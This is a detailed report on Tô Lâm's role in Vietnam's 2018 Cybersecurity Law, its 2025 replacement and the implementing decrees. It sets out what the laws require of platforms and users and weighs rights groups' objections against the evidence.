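# Tô Lâm, Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law and the criticism of security-first digital governance

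## Who is Tô Lâm, and how did his ministry come to write Vietnam's internet law?

Tô Lâm is the general secretary of the Communist Party of Vietnam, the most powerful post in the country, and has also been Vietnam's president since 2026. From 2016 to 2024 he ran the Ministry of Public Security, which is responsible for the national police and domestic security. During that time the ministry drafted the 2018 Cybersecurity Law and began enforcing it. The law required internet companies to store Vietnamese users' data inside the country, hand it to the police on written request and take down forbidden content within 24 hours. A second law, also from the ministry, replaced it on 1 July 2026.

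Critics of both laws object to the approach behind them as much as to particular clauses. This report calls that approach security-first digital governance, meaning rule-making that puts state security and political stability ahead of privacy and free expression and gives the police the leading role. The critics' concern has widened since Tô Lâm, as party leader, signed Resolution 57, the party's programme for AI and digital transformation.

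### The party, the Assembly and the ministry

Vietnam is a one-party state. The Politburo, a committee of fewer than twenty party leaders headed by the general secretary, sets the main lines of policy. The state has a president, who is head of state, a prime minister, who runs the government, and a National Assembly, which passes laws and elects the other two. Most of the Assembly's nearly 500 deputies belong to the party. Hookway's *Vietnam Tightens Grip on Internet With Data-Storage Law*, a Wall Street Journal report of June 2018, repeated the common view that the Assembly is a rubber stamp for the government. The outcome of the cybersecurity bill fits that view, but the debate fits it less well, because deputies publicly attacked one of the main clauses and the ministry rewrote it.

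Ministries draft most Vietnamese bills, but the Cybersecurity Law gave its drafter, the Ministry of Public Security, an unusual amount of power, since the specialised force that enforces the law is part of the ministry.

Tô Lâm joined that ministry in 1979 and became its minister in April 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Beware of Vietnam's New Authoritarian President*. He took the oath as president on 22 May 2024, after a power struggle in which several senior leaders lost their posts over corruption. The party made him general secretary that August, after Nguyễn Phú Trọng died. He gave up the presidency in October 2024 and regained it in 2026, according to ABC News' *A rights group warns Vietnam is ramping up arrests under broad laws* (2026).

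Human Rights Watch, a New York-based group and one of Tô Lâm's harshest critics, writes that his security forces "orchestrated" the 2018 law. He was answerable for the bill and defended it in person, but it is less clear that the idea was his. The National Assembly put a cybersecurity law on its legislative programme in July 2016, three months after he became minister. His predecessor at the ministry, Trần Đại Quang, had by then become president of Vietnam, and in August 2017 Quang published an article calling for tougher internet controls. Quang, still president, signed the order promulgating the law on 25 June 2018.

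### What the ministry said the law was for

The official reasons were partly technical. *Tài liệu giới thiệu Luật An ninh mạng*, an introduction to the law for Vietnamese readers by the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Justice, argues that international integration, the growth of information technology and the "4.0" industrial revolution had created urgent new demands on the protection of national security and public order. Ministry officials told deputies that they needed to trace the sources and methods of online crime. After the vote, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Lê Thị Thu Hằng, said that cyberattacks were growing fast and that Vietnam had lacked a legal framework against them.

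But the official idea of a threat also included political speech. In his August 2017 article, Quang complained that hostile forces were running online campaigns that damaged the reputation of party and state leaders, and he wanted a way to keep "bad or dangerous content" off news sites and blogs. An attack on a power station's control system and a blog post about a minister have little in common technically. The Asia Internet Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google and Facebook, made roughly this point in a September 2017 position paper. VnExpress' *Vietnam's cyber-security bill continues to cause jitters as promoter remains non-committal* (2017) reports that the coalition asked the government to deal with cybersecurity, data protection and online crime separately, and warned that the bill would look like a tool of censorship. The ministry kept the three subjects together in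 its bill.

### The quarrel over servers

The first draft came out on 6 June 2017, and public consultation ran from 8 June to 8 August. According to a note by Baker McKenzie lawyers on the legal news site Conventus Law (2018), an updated text went to the Assembly session that opened on 23 October, and deputies debated it in full session on 23 November. By January 2018 the published text had reached its fourteenth draft.

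Most of the early argument concerned one clause, which required foreign telecom and internet companies to obtain operating licences, open representative offices in Vietnam and keep in the country the servers that managed Vietnamese users' data.

The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the national business federation, wrote to the Assembly's defence and security committee that this went against Vietnam's commitments to the World Trade Organization and in its free trade agreement with the European Union. It also cited Article 14.13 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which Vietnam had signed in 2016 and which bars governments from making the use of local computing facilities a condition for doing business. Viet Nam News' *Draft law on Cyber Security debated* (2017) records the Chamber's more practical complaints that companies could not verify the identities users gave them and that meeting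 the 24-hour deadline for removing content would take money and staff. The US-ASEAN Business Council's representative in Vietnam, Vũ Tú Thành, doubted that a server's location mattered much compared with the protection of the data on it.

Báo Nghệ An's *Regulations requiring Facebook and Google to place servers in Vietnam* (2017) reports arguments for the requirement from Vietnamese information security specialists. One of them, Nguyễn Hồng Vân, asked what would happen if someone used foreign services to collect the locations and habits of Vietnamese people without the state knowing or being able to do anything about it. The article also mentions a foreign beer company that had asked, so far without success, for the removal of false clips about fake beer under its brand. Another specialist expected Facebook to comply for commercial reasons, given its 64 million accounts in Vietnam.

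Both camps tended to overlook the servers already in the country. Vietnamese network operators were renting space to Google and Facebook, in some cases free of charge. In January 2018 Google had 1,781 servers there and Facebook had 441, according to an official count reported in Hanoi Times. The demand for local servers was therefore not impossible to meet. But the existing servers had not given the authorities the control they wanted. This tends to support what Huỳnh Thành Đạt, a deputy and head of the national university in Ho Chi Minh City, told the Assembly, which was that a company could put its servers in Vietnam and still refuse to cooperate.

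### What Tô Lâm himself said

Tô Lâm spoke for the bill when deputies discussed it in groups on 13 November 2017. His best-known remark from that day was reported in several versions. Doanh Nhân Plus, a Vietnamese business magazine citing the news site VietNamNet, reported him saying that if Vietnam gave up using the network for the sake of cybersecurity, it would plainly be very backward, "không thể chơi được với ai" (literally, unable to play with anyone) and unable to integrate with the world. The English edition of VnExpress used "shut down the internet" instead of "not using" the network, which is more dramatic but means much the same. He went on to say that nobody could block or hinder the development of the internet for any reason.

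The rest of the speech, in Báo Nghệ An's *Senior Lieutenant General To Lam* (2017), is more mixed than the remark suggests. He said that the law had to protect people's privacy as well as national security, and that joining the online world was risky "if we do not take control". He asked for rules on digital evidence so that investigators could use recovered files in court. He compared the flow of information to the circulation of blood, which must not clog, but added that good blood carries oxygen, while too much "black blood" causes headaches and affects the nerves. A listener could take this as a promise to keep information moving or as a reason to filter it, and he did not say which he meant.

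He made no commitment on the server rule, and deputies kept objecting after he had spoken. Nguyễn Việt Dũng, from Ho Chi Minh City, asked whether Facebook, which did business in 200 countries, was supposed to put servers in all of them. Nguyễn Sĩ Cường, deputy head of the foreign affairs committee, went through the trade commitments. Vũ Trọng Kim said he had never felt so confused when commenting on a bill.

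On 10 January 2018, Tô Lâm made the concession to the Assembly's Standing Committee, which runs the Assembly's business between sessions. He explained that servers "also handle many other activities", so the bill no longer required servers, only data. He then gave a reason for the data requirement that he had not stressed in November. In the translation Conventus Law gives, users' data and other important data are "the property and resource of Vietnam" and "thus must be under our supervision". Hanoi Times' *No foreign server required to be hosted in Vietnam* also reports that he called the data a national asset. This is hard to reconcile with what he had said about privacy. If data about a person belongs to the nation and the police supervise it, that person's privacy is protected from companies and criminals but not obviously from the state.

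Other officials went further than Tô Lâm. Hoàng Phước Thuận, head of the ministry's cybersecurity department, told the same meeting that foreign providers would have to supply systems allowing Vietnam to control the data. Đinh Thế Cường, head of information technology at the Ministry of Defence, said the location of servers was unimportant and that "we must be able to control all information going in and out". He added that the government had told his ministry to build a national firewall and run it with the police. Nguyễn Thị Kim Ngân, who chaired the National Assembly, was uneasy, and VnExpress quotes her urging the drafters to keep Vietnam off the list of countries that block the internet.

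The ministry conceded little, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. On the firm's reading, a company that must store data in Vietnam needs servers there, owned or rented. In one respect the final text was stricter than the January draft, which had required a local office only from services with at least 10,000 Vietnamese users, or where the government requested one. The law as passed has no such threshold, and Tran and Treutler (2018), in *Vietnam Mid-Year Technology, Media, and Telecommunications Law Review*, wondered whether a small social network for pet lovers would now have to open a branch.

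### Foreign pressure, protests and the vote

In August 2017 the ambassadors of the United States, Canada, Australia and EU countries, along with the head of the EU delegation, wrote to Ngân that they supported parts of the draft but that others seemed to breach international commitments. In June 2018 the United States and Canada asked for a delay, and the US Embassy warned of "serious obstacles" to Vietnam's digital future. Thirteen Vietnamese IT associations also requested a postponement, and private citizens circulated their own petition. The Vietnam Digital Communications Association estimated that the law could cost 1.7 percent of GDP growth and 3.1 percent of foreign investment. The Associated Press's *Vietnam passes cybersecurity law despite privacy concerns* (2018) reports these figures without showing how they were calculated, so they deserve some caution.

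On the weekend before the vote, large crowds protested across the country. Most came out against a different bill, on special economic zones, which would have let foreign investors lease land for up to 99 years. Many people feared that Chinese companies would use the leases to gain a foothold on Vietnamese territory. Human Rights Watch (2018) described thousands of demonstrators in Ho Chi Minh City, Hanoi, Nha Trang, Bình Thuận province and elsewhere, with hundreds of arrests and reports of assaults by police.

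Accounts differ on how far the crowds were also protesting against the cybersecurity bill. Vu's *Vietnamese Hold Nationwide Demonstrations on Sunday to Protest Two Bills*, an activist's account that puts the turnout in the tens of thousands, gives the two bills equal weight and quotes banners such as "Cyber Security Law means Silencing People". Civicus Monitor's *Police detain and beat protestors demonstrating against new laws* (2018) also names both bills. Hookway describes land leases as the main grievance, with "some of the demonstrators" also angry about the internet law. Human Rights Watch (2018), in a later statement on the arrest of William Nguyen, an American student, said the online calls to protest had mentioned both drafts. The cybersecurity bill was probably a real but secondary cause. The government promised to review the plan for the zones but did not give way on the cybersecurity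 bill.

The Assembly voted on 12 June 2018, with police barricades on the roads to the building. Võ Trọng Việt, chairman of its defence and security committee, told deputies that the law was "extremely necessary". He granted that it might raise foreign companies' costs, and he answered the treaty objection by pointing to the security exceptions in the trade agreements. The agreements do contain those exceptions, but he did not argue in any detail that they cover the stored data of ordinary Facebook users, which was the point in dispute.

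The National Assembly passed the law by 423 votes to 15, with 28 abstentions. VTV's *National Assembly passes Cyber Security Law* (2018) counts 466 deputies present, so 90.8 percent of them voted in favour. The 423 votes were also 86.86 percent of the full membership of 487, as Ngoc Thanh's *The National Assembly voted to pass the Law on Cyber Security* (2018) correctly reports. Many reports, including Viet Nam News' *NA passes Cybersecurity Law* (2018) and the review by Tran and Treutler, mistakenly give 86.86 percent as the share of deputies present.

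Three days later Thuận said that Facebook and Google had found the law "appropriate" and had not objected. Viet Tuan (2018), in *Facebook, Google okay with Vietnam's cybersecurity law*, could not reach either company for comment. Thuận may have truthfully reported what their representatives told him privately, but both companies had long opposed the law publicly through the Asia Internet Coalition. Its managing director, Jeff Paine, said on the day of the vote that the group was disappointed and that the law would hold back investment and small businesses.

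In July, seventeen members of the US Congress wrote to the heads of Facebook and Google, urging them to resist the law's requirements. Lê Thị Thu Hằng again responded for Hanoi. According to VnExpress, she said that the law had gone through several rounds of open consultation and that foreign companies should obey the law in Vietnam, as in any other country where they operate.

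## What did the 2018 law require, and what changed in 2026?

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2018) defines "cybersecurity" in an unusual way. Engineers normally use the word for keeping systems and data safe from intruders, but Article 2.1 defines it as the assurance that activities in cyberspace will not harm national security, social order and safety, or anyone's lawful rights and interests. Under this definition, a Facebook post can breach cybersecurity even if nobody has broken into anything. A good part of the law does deal with intruders, including Articles 10 to 15, which set inspection and incident rules for critical systems in fields such as energy, banking and health. The controversy was mostly about Articles 16 and 26.

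### What the 2018 law demanded

Article 16 banned propaganda against the state, incitement to riot or disorder, insults and slander, false information about goods and finance, and false information that confused the public or made officials' work difficult. Propaganda included "distortion or defamation" of the authorities and insults to leaders, famous people and national heroes. Article 8 also banned distorting history and denying the achievements of the revolution. Some of these offences required a false statement, but insulting a leader did not. The law did not define distortion and had no exception for satire or opinion.

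Article 26 turned the list into duties for any company, Vietnamese or foreign, that provided telecom, internet or other online services in Vietnam. The company had to:

- check users' information when they registered accounts, and give user information to the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity force on written request (Article 26.2a);
- delete forbidden content within 24 hours of a request from that force or from the Ministry of Information and Communications, and keep system logs for investigators (26.2b);
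- cut off service to people who posted such content, when either ministry asked (26.2c);
- store in Vietnam its users' personal information, data on their relationships and the data they generated there, if it collected or processed such data (26.3);
- open a branch or representative office in Vietnam, if it was a foreign company covered by the storage duty (26.3).

These steps required only a police request, not a court order, and Article 26 gave companies no procedure for contesting a request before they complied. The law mentioned trials only as part of ordinary criminal procedure. Article 36 made the Ministry of Public Security responsible for resolving complaints, presumably including those about its own requests.

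In emergencies, Article 21 let the prime minister, or the minister of public security with the prime minister's authorisation, suspend network information in an area or disconnect the country's international gateways. The grounds included large cyberattacks, but also "inciting information" that might lead to riots.

### How Decree 53 narrowed data localisation

The storage clause applied less broadly in practice than its wording suggested. Article 26.4 left the details to the government, which settled them only in 2022, in Decree 53. The decree required all domestic companies to keep the data in Vietnam. Tilleke & Gibbins' *What Do Vietnam's New Data Localization Requirements Mean for Domestic Enterprises* explains that the duty could apply to foreign companies in only ten types of service, and only under certain conditions. According to The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Cybersecurity*, those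 conditions were that someone had used the company's service to break the cybersecurity law and that the company had failed to cooperate with the authorities over it.

Even then, a foreign company did not have to comply until the ministry issued a decision naming it. HKBAV, a Hong Kong business association in Vietnam, wrote that companies at risk could have "some peace of mind" until that happened. It was less positive about the position of domestic companies, which all had to comply without a clear deadline or grace period.

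For foreign platforms, data localisation worked mainly as a threat. They risked having to bring their data to Vietnam only if they resisted removing posts or answering police requests.

### A faster law, and one ministry in charge

The 2018 law took nearly two years to reach a vote, with two months of public comment, while its replacement took five months, with 20 days for comment. The National Assembly passed the new law on 10 December 2025, the same day as the AI Law. Huyen Trang (2025) writes in *National Assembly passes Law on Cybersecurity*, the ministry's own report, that 434 of the 443 deputies present voted for it. That is 98 percent, compared with 90.8 percent in 2018.

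Lương Tam Quang, who had succeeded Tô Lâm as minister of public security, told deputies that the bill merged the 2018 law with the 2015 Law on Cyberinformation Security, so it introduced no new policies and did not change the functions of ministries.

The point about functions is defensible, but only because the main change had already happened. In a government reorganisation in early 2025, the Ministry of Information and Communications ceased to exist and the Ministry of Public Security took over its network security work. Article 38 of the 2018 law had the information ministry request removals and help counter anti-state information. In the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025), Article 39 assigns both tasks to the Ministry of Public Security. The civilian ministry had never been much of a check on the police, since either could order a removal alone, but now the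 process involves no second ministry.

The claim that the bill contained no new policies is harder to accept. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Law on Cybersecurity Comes into Operation on 1 July 2026*, a law firm's summary, finds that the new law largely keeps the old principles but lists more prohibited acts. Several duties on companies are also new or stricter.

| Subject | 2018 law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
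| IP address identification | No specific duty; companies keep system logs (Art. 26.2) | Companies identify the users of IP addresses and inform the police (Art. 41.5) |
| Account verification | At registration (Art. 26.2) | At registration (Art. 25.2); Decree 333 adds a phone or ID check |
| User data for the police | On written request, no deadline (Art. 26.2) | On request by letter, email or phone, within 24 hours, or 3 in emergencies (Art. 25.2) |
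| Removal of content | Within 24 hours (Art. 26.2) | Within 24 hours, or 6 in urgent national security cases (Art. 25.2) |
| Calls for boycotts | Not listed | Forbidden if they harm a business or its reputation (Art. 13.3) |
| Deepfakes | Not listed | Illegal impersonation by AI forbidden (Art. 7.2) |
| Local data storage and offices | Required (Art. 26.3) | Required (Art. 25.3) |

The final text of the 2025 law restates the data localisation duty in Article 25.3, along with the local office requirement, and again leaves the details to the government. An early draft dropped data localisation, so accounts based on that draft can mislead. Police requests still need no court order.

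The ban on calls for boycotts applies even when the claims behind them are true, because the wording requires only damage to the company. It could cover someone who urged people to stop buying from a factory that really had poisoned a river. Article 13 also adds bans on incomplete maps of Vietnam and on propaganda that harms the state's international reputation, even indirectly.

The deepfake clause is clearly useful against fraud, and the word "illegally" limits its scope. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Cybersecurity Law to come into effect 1 July 2026* (2026), another law firm's note, describes it as a ban on unlawfully faking images, videos or voices. But the clause also covers creating or posting the content forbidden in Article 7.1, which includes insults to leaders. An AI cartoon of a politician might therefore be an offence even if it fooled nobody.

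In a less noticed change, the 2025 law appears to require platforms to search for forbidden content themselves. Article 16.6 of the 2018 law required system operators to block or remove such content when the police asked. Article 14.1 of the 2025 law requires operators and online services to prevent, detect and remove it on their own systems "or upon request". Much depends on how the ministry enforces the clause.

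### The decrees that carry out the new law

VietnamPlus' *PM issues plan to enforce Law on Cybersecurity* reports that the prime minister's plan called for the detailed rules to be issued before the law took effect on 1 July 2026. The main rules came seven weeks late, on 19 August. The longest of them on companies' duties, the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026), took effect the same day.

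Article 16 of the decree makes anonymity much harder. Platforms must verify each account with a Vietnamese mobile number or, failing that, a personal identification number or another lawful electronic ID. Only verified accounts may post, share or interact. Anyone who livestreams to sell things must verify with a personal identification number.

Articles 21 to 23 cover IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. Many customers can share one public address, so the address alone often does not reveal who posted something. Internet providers must therefore also log the time, the port (a number that separates connections sharing an address) and the subscriber. They must also record the destination address, so the logs can show which servers a customer contacted, though not what the customer read there. Providers must keep the logs for at least 12 months and be able to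 extract data for the police in real time. On request, they must hand over the customer's name, personal identification number and registered phone number or connection address within 24 hours, or within three hours in urgent cases.

Three illegal posts in 30 days can lead to an account lock of up to 60 days, and ten in 90 days to a lock of up to 180 days. A single post that infringes national security can lead to an indefinite lock. The decree allows platforms to restore an account if, for instance, the authorities made an error. It also requires the police to get written approval from a competent official before they apply a protective measure such as a removal request, and it makes officers answerable for abuse. These are real limits, but the administration applies them itself, without a judge.

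Foreign companies keep most of the relief they had under Decree 53. Decree 333 requires them to store data and open an office in Vietnam only if they fail to comply after three written requests in six months and the minister then issues a decision. They have 12 months to comply with that decision. But partial compliance counts as failure, so a platform that removes most of the posts on a police list and contests the rest could still be required to store data and open an office. The decree also expands the list of covered services from ten types to eleven by adding "online applications", a term that could include almost any online service.

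Decree 327/2026 allows the authorities to block a foreign system on seven grounds, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Cybersecurity obligations of foreign-operated platforms tightened*. They include refusing to remove content, refusing to supply data to investigators, and failing to store data or open an office as the law requires. Under Decree 333, most foreign companies have no duty to open an office until the minister decides that they must. *Vietnam to block non-compliant foreign digital platforms* (Bach Duong, 2026) gives the broader impression that any foreign company without a local office faces a block.

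### The "national firewall"

The 2025 law gives the old plan for a national firewall a limited legal basis. Article 10.2 lists "researching and developing a national firewall system" among measures for protecting information systems, with the stated purpose of stopping threats and repairing incidents. The article sets no date, budget or design, and Decree 333 does not implement it.

For now, the firewall is a research task, but the authorities can block a good deal without it. Article 18 of Decree 333 requires telecom and internet companies to connect to a technical system through which they receive blocking requests and report what they did in response.

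### Fines and the commune police

The fine of up to 50 million đồng (about $1,900) that many news reports mention comes from a different decree, 174/2026, in force since 1 July. SGGP's *Vietnam to hike fines for social media violations under new decree* (2026) reports fines of 20 to 30 million đồng for sharing false, distorted or defamatory information on social media. Fines rise to 30 to 50 million đồng for false information that causes public panic or harms the economy, according to Việt Nam News' *Sharing fake news on social media can result in fines* (2026).

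Seven weeks later, the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) raised the maximum possible fine. It caps cybersecurity fines at 100 million đồng for individuals and 200 million for organisations, and it takes precedence over other decrees for cybersecurity offences. It penalises spreading "unverified" as well as false information, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree*. Even the lower fines are heavy for an individual, but 200 million đồng (under $8,000) is trivial for a large platform, to which the threat of a block matters far more.

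Decree 330 also extends the power to fine to communes, the lowest level of government. *Commune Police Granted Power to Fine Up to 100 Million Đồng* (2026), published in the independent online magazine The Vietnamese, reports a limit of 100 million đồng for online "distortion". Article 7 of the decree sets the maximum each officer can fine an organisation and halves it for individuals, so if the magazine's figure applies to organisations, the limit for one person would be 50 million. Local officers can now decide what counts as distortion, perhaps in a dispute about their own commune's officials.

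Teaching others how to get around website blocks is also an offence. The Vietnamese's *20 Million Đồng Fine for Teaching How to Circumvent Việt Nam's Internet* (2026) points out that the public does not know which websites are legally restricted.

### One cartoon under two laws

Suppose Lan, who lives in Đà Nẵng, uses a nickname on a foreign social network. After a flood, she posts a cartoon of the city's chairman rowing down a main street, with the caption "Our new metro line is open". The police decide that the cartoon defames the authorities, and neither law has an exception for jokes.

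If she posted the cartoon in 2020, the police would send the platform a written request for her details. Article 26 set no deadline for the answer, which might contain only an email address and an IP address. The police would then have to ask her internet provider which customer had used that IP address, and the provider could tell them only if its logs were good enough. The platform would have to remove the cartoon within 24 hours of a request from either ministry. The fine would be set under an earlier decree, at lower rates than today's.

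If she posted it in September 2026, the platform should already have her phone number, because she could not post without verification. The police could ask for her details by email or telephone. The platform would have 24 hours to answer and the internet provider another 24, so the police could have her name and identification number within two days. If they called the case urgent, the two steps could take six hours.

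The platform would again have 24 hours to remove the cartoon, or six if the police treated it as an urgent threat to national security. Lan could lose her account for up to 60 days if she made two more such posts that month. If the platform refused to act, it would risk being blocked in Vietnam, so it would have a strong reason to comply.

Lan's fine would probably be 20 to 30 million đồng if the police used the rates in Decree 174. Decree 330 would allow up to 100 million for the most serious violations. An officer could issue the penalty electronically. If Lan had no digital signature, she could confirm her identity for the record with a facial image or a fingerprint. If the police saw signs of a crime in the cartoon, they would pass the file on for possible prosecution.

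## What do human rights and press freedom groups object to, and does the evidence support them?

Six organisations make most of the case against the law. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International cover human rights in general, Reporters Without Borders covers press freedom, and ARTICLE 19 covers free expression. Freedom House, based in Washington, scores countries on political and internet freedom, and The 88 Project tracks political arrests in Vietnam. All six campaign as well as conduct research, and Vietnam bans independent human rights groups, which makes their claims harder to check. The government answers them mainly through diplomats and state media. The two sides disagree about whether the state was entitled to punish people for their posts, but seldom about who posted what, since the police publicise many of the cases themselves.

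### The test in human rights law

Vietnam has been a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights since 1982. The treaty protects free expression and lets governments restrict it only if the restriction meets all three conditions that Amnesty International described in its *Open Letter* (2018) to the National Assembly. A law must define the restriction precisely enough for people to know what to avoid. The restriction must serve a permitted purpose, such as protecting national security, public order or other people's reputations. It must also be necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it.

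A ban on using deepfakes for fraud is fairly easy to justify, but a ban on insulting national heroes is harder. The government can say that the ban on insults protects public order, but it would also have to show that a particular insult threatened order and that a milder measure would not have worked.

Vietnam defended its record in July 2025 before the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to UN Geneva's *In Dialogue with Viet Nam* (2025), the delegation said that the state safeguarded free expression, but that nobody could use it to violate the rights of others or harm social order. This answer addresses the purpose of the restrictions, but not whether they are precise and necessary, which is what critics mostly dispute.

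The delegation also said that the Covenant takes precedence wherever Vietnamese law conflicts with it. That would be a strong safeguard if national courts applied the Covenant, but the UN Human Rights Committee regretted in its *Concluding observations on the fourth periodic report of Viet Nam* (2025) that they had not. The Committee also found Vietnam's restrictions on rights overly broad, particularly those based on national security.

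### Vague offences

Human Rights Watch (2018) objected that the cybersecurity bill punished false information even if the person did not know it was false. Amnesty argued in its letter that the bans on "distorting history" and insulting leaders were too imprecise for anyone to follow.

Criminal cases give some idea of how officials interpret such words. Human Rights Watch's *We'll All Be Arrested Soon* (2025) describes the trial of Nguyễn Thái Hùng, an electronics repairman with a political YouTube channel. The provincial information office reviewed 21 of his videos and concluded that they distorted the truth and defamed the authorities. His lawyer told the appeal court that Hùng knew of this conclusion but had received no concrete examples of what he had said wrong. The court upheld his four-year sentence. Thạch Rine, an ethnic Khmer man, was sentenced to six months for posting an animation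 in which a portrait of Hồ Chí Minh turned into a monster. Both men were convicted under the Penal Code, but the 2018 Cybersecurity Law uses much the same vocabulary.

People are also fined for milder material. During Hanoi's record heatwave in June 2026, pictures circulated of rice grains bursting into popcorn as they dried in the sun. Alam (2026) reports in *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* that the Ministry of Public Security fined the person behind them 7.5 million đồng ($285) for spreading false information. Other people were fined for sharing a ghost story and for a meme about a biofuel that the government had made compulsory.

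The ministry's announcement warned against false information that affects security, public order or people's legitimate interests. The popcorn claim was false, but it is hard to see how it endangered anyone. Lana Z., who leads ARTICLE 19's work on technology and withheld her full name for safety, told Alam that penalties for satire, memes and folklore suggest a very broad reading of the rules. The police's public summaries are short, so one or two of the posts may have been worse than they sound. Even so, the cases support the objection well, because the ministry chose to publicize them.

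### Police access to personal data

Human Rights Watch warned in 2018 that access to user data without a court order would make it easier to identify and prosecute peaceful critics. Amnesty wanted access to require an independent warrant based on reasonable suspicion of a particular person. The 2025 Cybersecurity Law kept the police's direct access and shortened the deadlines, so the objection still applies to the law as written.

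There is much less evidence of how the police use the power. None of these groups says how many users the police have identified through a platform. Prosecutions are not clear evidence of its use either, because many defendants livestreamed under their own names and the police needed no help finding them.

Alam quotes a report on the law's draft decree in which the ministry argued that criminals were using AI and deepfakes for scams, and that foreign services had been hard to manage without a mechanism for storing data in Vietnam for investigations. Online fraud is a serious problem, and police anywhere need account details to pursue it. That is a good argument for giving police access, but it does not explain why a judge should have no say, at least in non-urgent cases.

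The ministry's complaint about storage suggests that the 2018 law's data localisation duty had yielded little from foreign companies. Amnesty International (2018) had warned on the day of the vote that companies might have to hand over "potentially vast amounts of data". That warning may have overestimated the law's effect on the large foreign platforms, but the complaint concerns storage and does not show how many individual requests the platforms answered.

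### Pressure on platforms to remove too much

Kian Vesteinsson, deputy director for research at Freedom House, told Alam that the new six-hour limit for urgent removals gives platforms too little time to judge whether a post breaks Vietnamese law. A platform that fears penalties will remove the post to be safe. He mentioned both "incredibly excessive fines" and blocking, though only blocking seriously threatens a large company. In May 2025 the authorities ordered internet providers to block Telegram, alleging that criminals and opposition groups were using it.

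Facebook has given way to such a threat before. Reporters Without Borders' *One year into his rule* (2025) reports that in late 2020, after the government had threatened to block it, the platform admitted restricting 2,200 pieces of content in Vietnam at official request, mostly posts accused of anti-state propaganda. The figure is valuable because it comes from the platform itself, but it is six years old and cannot show the effects of the 2025 law.

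Removals on this scale also began before either law. In July 2017 the information minister, Trương Minh Tuấn, reported that Google and Facebook had taken down 3,367 clips with "bad and poisonous content" at his ministry's request. The 2018 law then required platforms to comply with such requests by a deadline.

The totals also do not show how much of the removal was excessive. Vietnamese law forbids so much that a platform could follow it exactly and still take down speech that the Covenant protects. A researcher would need to see the posts or the requests themselves to measure the kind of error Vesteinsson describes.

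The government replies that other countries regulate content too. VietnamPlus' *Op-ed* (2026), from the state news agency, points to Western laws on terrorism, state secrets and online misinformation, and accuses Reporters Without Borders of calling the same measures "necessary" in the West and repressive in Vietnam. Short deadlines are not unique to Vietnam. India cut its limit for removing flagged content from 36 hours to three in February 2026. But the charge of a double standard does not fit Freedom House very well. Its *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) criticises India's rule for the same reason as Vietnam's, and also faults an American law on intimate images for lacking safeguards against false reports.

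### Fines, warnings and self-censorship

The police now fine or warn far more people than they arrest. Some of the best figures come from state media, which have no motive to embarrass the police but may want to frighten readers. Viet Nam News' *Vietnamese police continue crackdown on anti-state social media activity* (2026) reports a campaign against people who had commented on or shared posts linked to Lê Trung Khoa. Khoa lives in Germany, and in December 2025 a Hanoi court sentenced him in his absence to 15 years for anti-state propaganda.

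Police in four places summoned, questioned, warned or penalised more than 320 people for reacting to one exile's output. In Sơn La province, police summoned more than 50 people, warned 46 and fined four a total of just over 30 million đồng ($1,140). Police in Quảng Ngãi summoned, warned or penalised 63 people, those in Hà Tĩnh summoned and warned 135, and those in Đà Nẵng questioned 79.

Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Vietnam 2025* reports that in November 2025 police in several provinces threatened or fined people over posts about deadly floods and the relief effort, with at least 52 cases in Đắk Lắk alone. The government has a better case here than in the popcorn case, since a false rumour about a dam can get people killed. But people also need to be able to complain when aid does not arrive, and a ban on "false information" lets local officials treat those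 complaints as rumours.

Lana Z. thinks fining ordinary users is easier at scale than prosecuting them and still has a strong deterrent effect. The police often publish the person's initials, home area and a photograph with the face obscured, so one fine can serve as a warning to thousands of readers.

It is difficult to know how much people now censor themselves, because posts that nobody writes leave no trace. An administrator of a Vietnamese pro-Palestinian page told Alam that the law "makes people police themselves" and that its ban on harmful boycott calls meant the movement to boycott Israel would never happen in Vietnam, but this is one person's opinion. The Sơn La cases are firmer evidence that behaviour changes, since the people questioned deleted their comments, left the groups and signed promises not to do it again. However, they did so in front of the police, which is a more direct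 form of control than self-censorship.

Amnesty was partly right when it said in June 2018 that there was "no safe place left" to speak freely. Vietnamese people kept criticising the government online. Nguyễn Thái Hùng posted about 300 videos between 2020 and 2022 and gained around 40,000 subscribers. But he was not safe. Men in electricity company uniforms broke into his home and took him away during a livestream.

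### A ministry that writes and enforces the rules

Brad Adams, then Asia director at Human Rights Watch, said in 2018 that it was "no coincidence" that the Ministry of Public Security had drafted the bill. Reporters Without Borders calls Tô Lâm a key figure in the suppression of independent journalism and describes the law as a tool of censorship closely modelled on China's.

The ministry has gained other roles since then. In February 2025 it took control of MobiFone, the country's third-largest mobile operator. In August 2025 it founded the Digital Trust Alliance, a coalition of more than 300 influencers and "key opinion leaders" officially meant to fight misinformation. Amnesty reports that civil society groups regard the alliance as a new outlet for propaganda, alongside Committee 35 and the army's Force 47, which argue with critics online. Force 47 had more than 10,000 members by the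 end of 2017, according to a general quoted by Human Rights Watch. The alliance is a concern because the ministry behind it can also have its opponents' posts removed and their authors fined. Trying to persuade people is not in itself censorship, and governments everywhere pay for publicity.

The ministry's press arm replies that the law is "an important legal tool" that protects citizens' rights as well as security. Interior ministries elsewhere also draft policing bills, but courts in most democracies can overrule them. Human Rights Watch writes that every Vietnamese judge is a party member and that courts in recent history have convicted every defendant in politically sensitive cases.

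Another drafter might not have produced a freer internet. The civilian information ministry was already demanding content removals in 2017, and it answered to the same party.

### Counting arrests and prison sentences

The 88 Project documented 56 political arrests in 2025, twice as many as in 2022 and the third annual increase in a row. The group counts only people it can name and whose cases it can follow, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Its co-director, Ben Swanton, believes the real number is much higher. The foreign ministry did not respond to the AP's questions.

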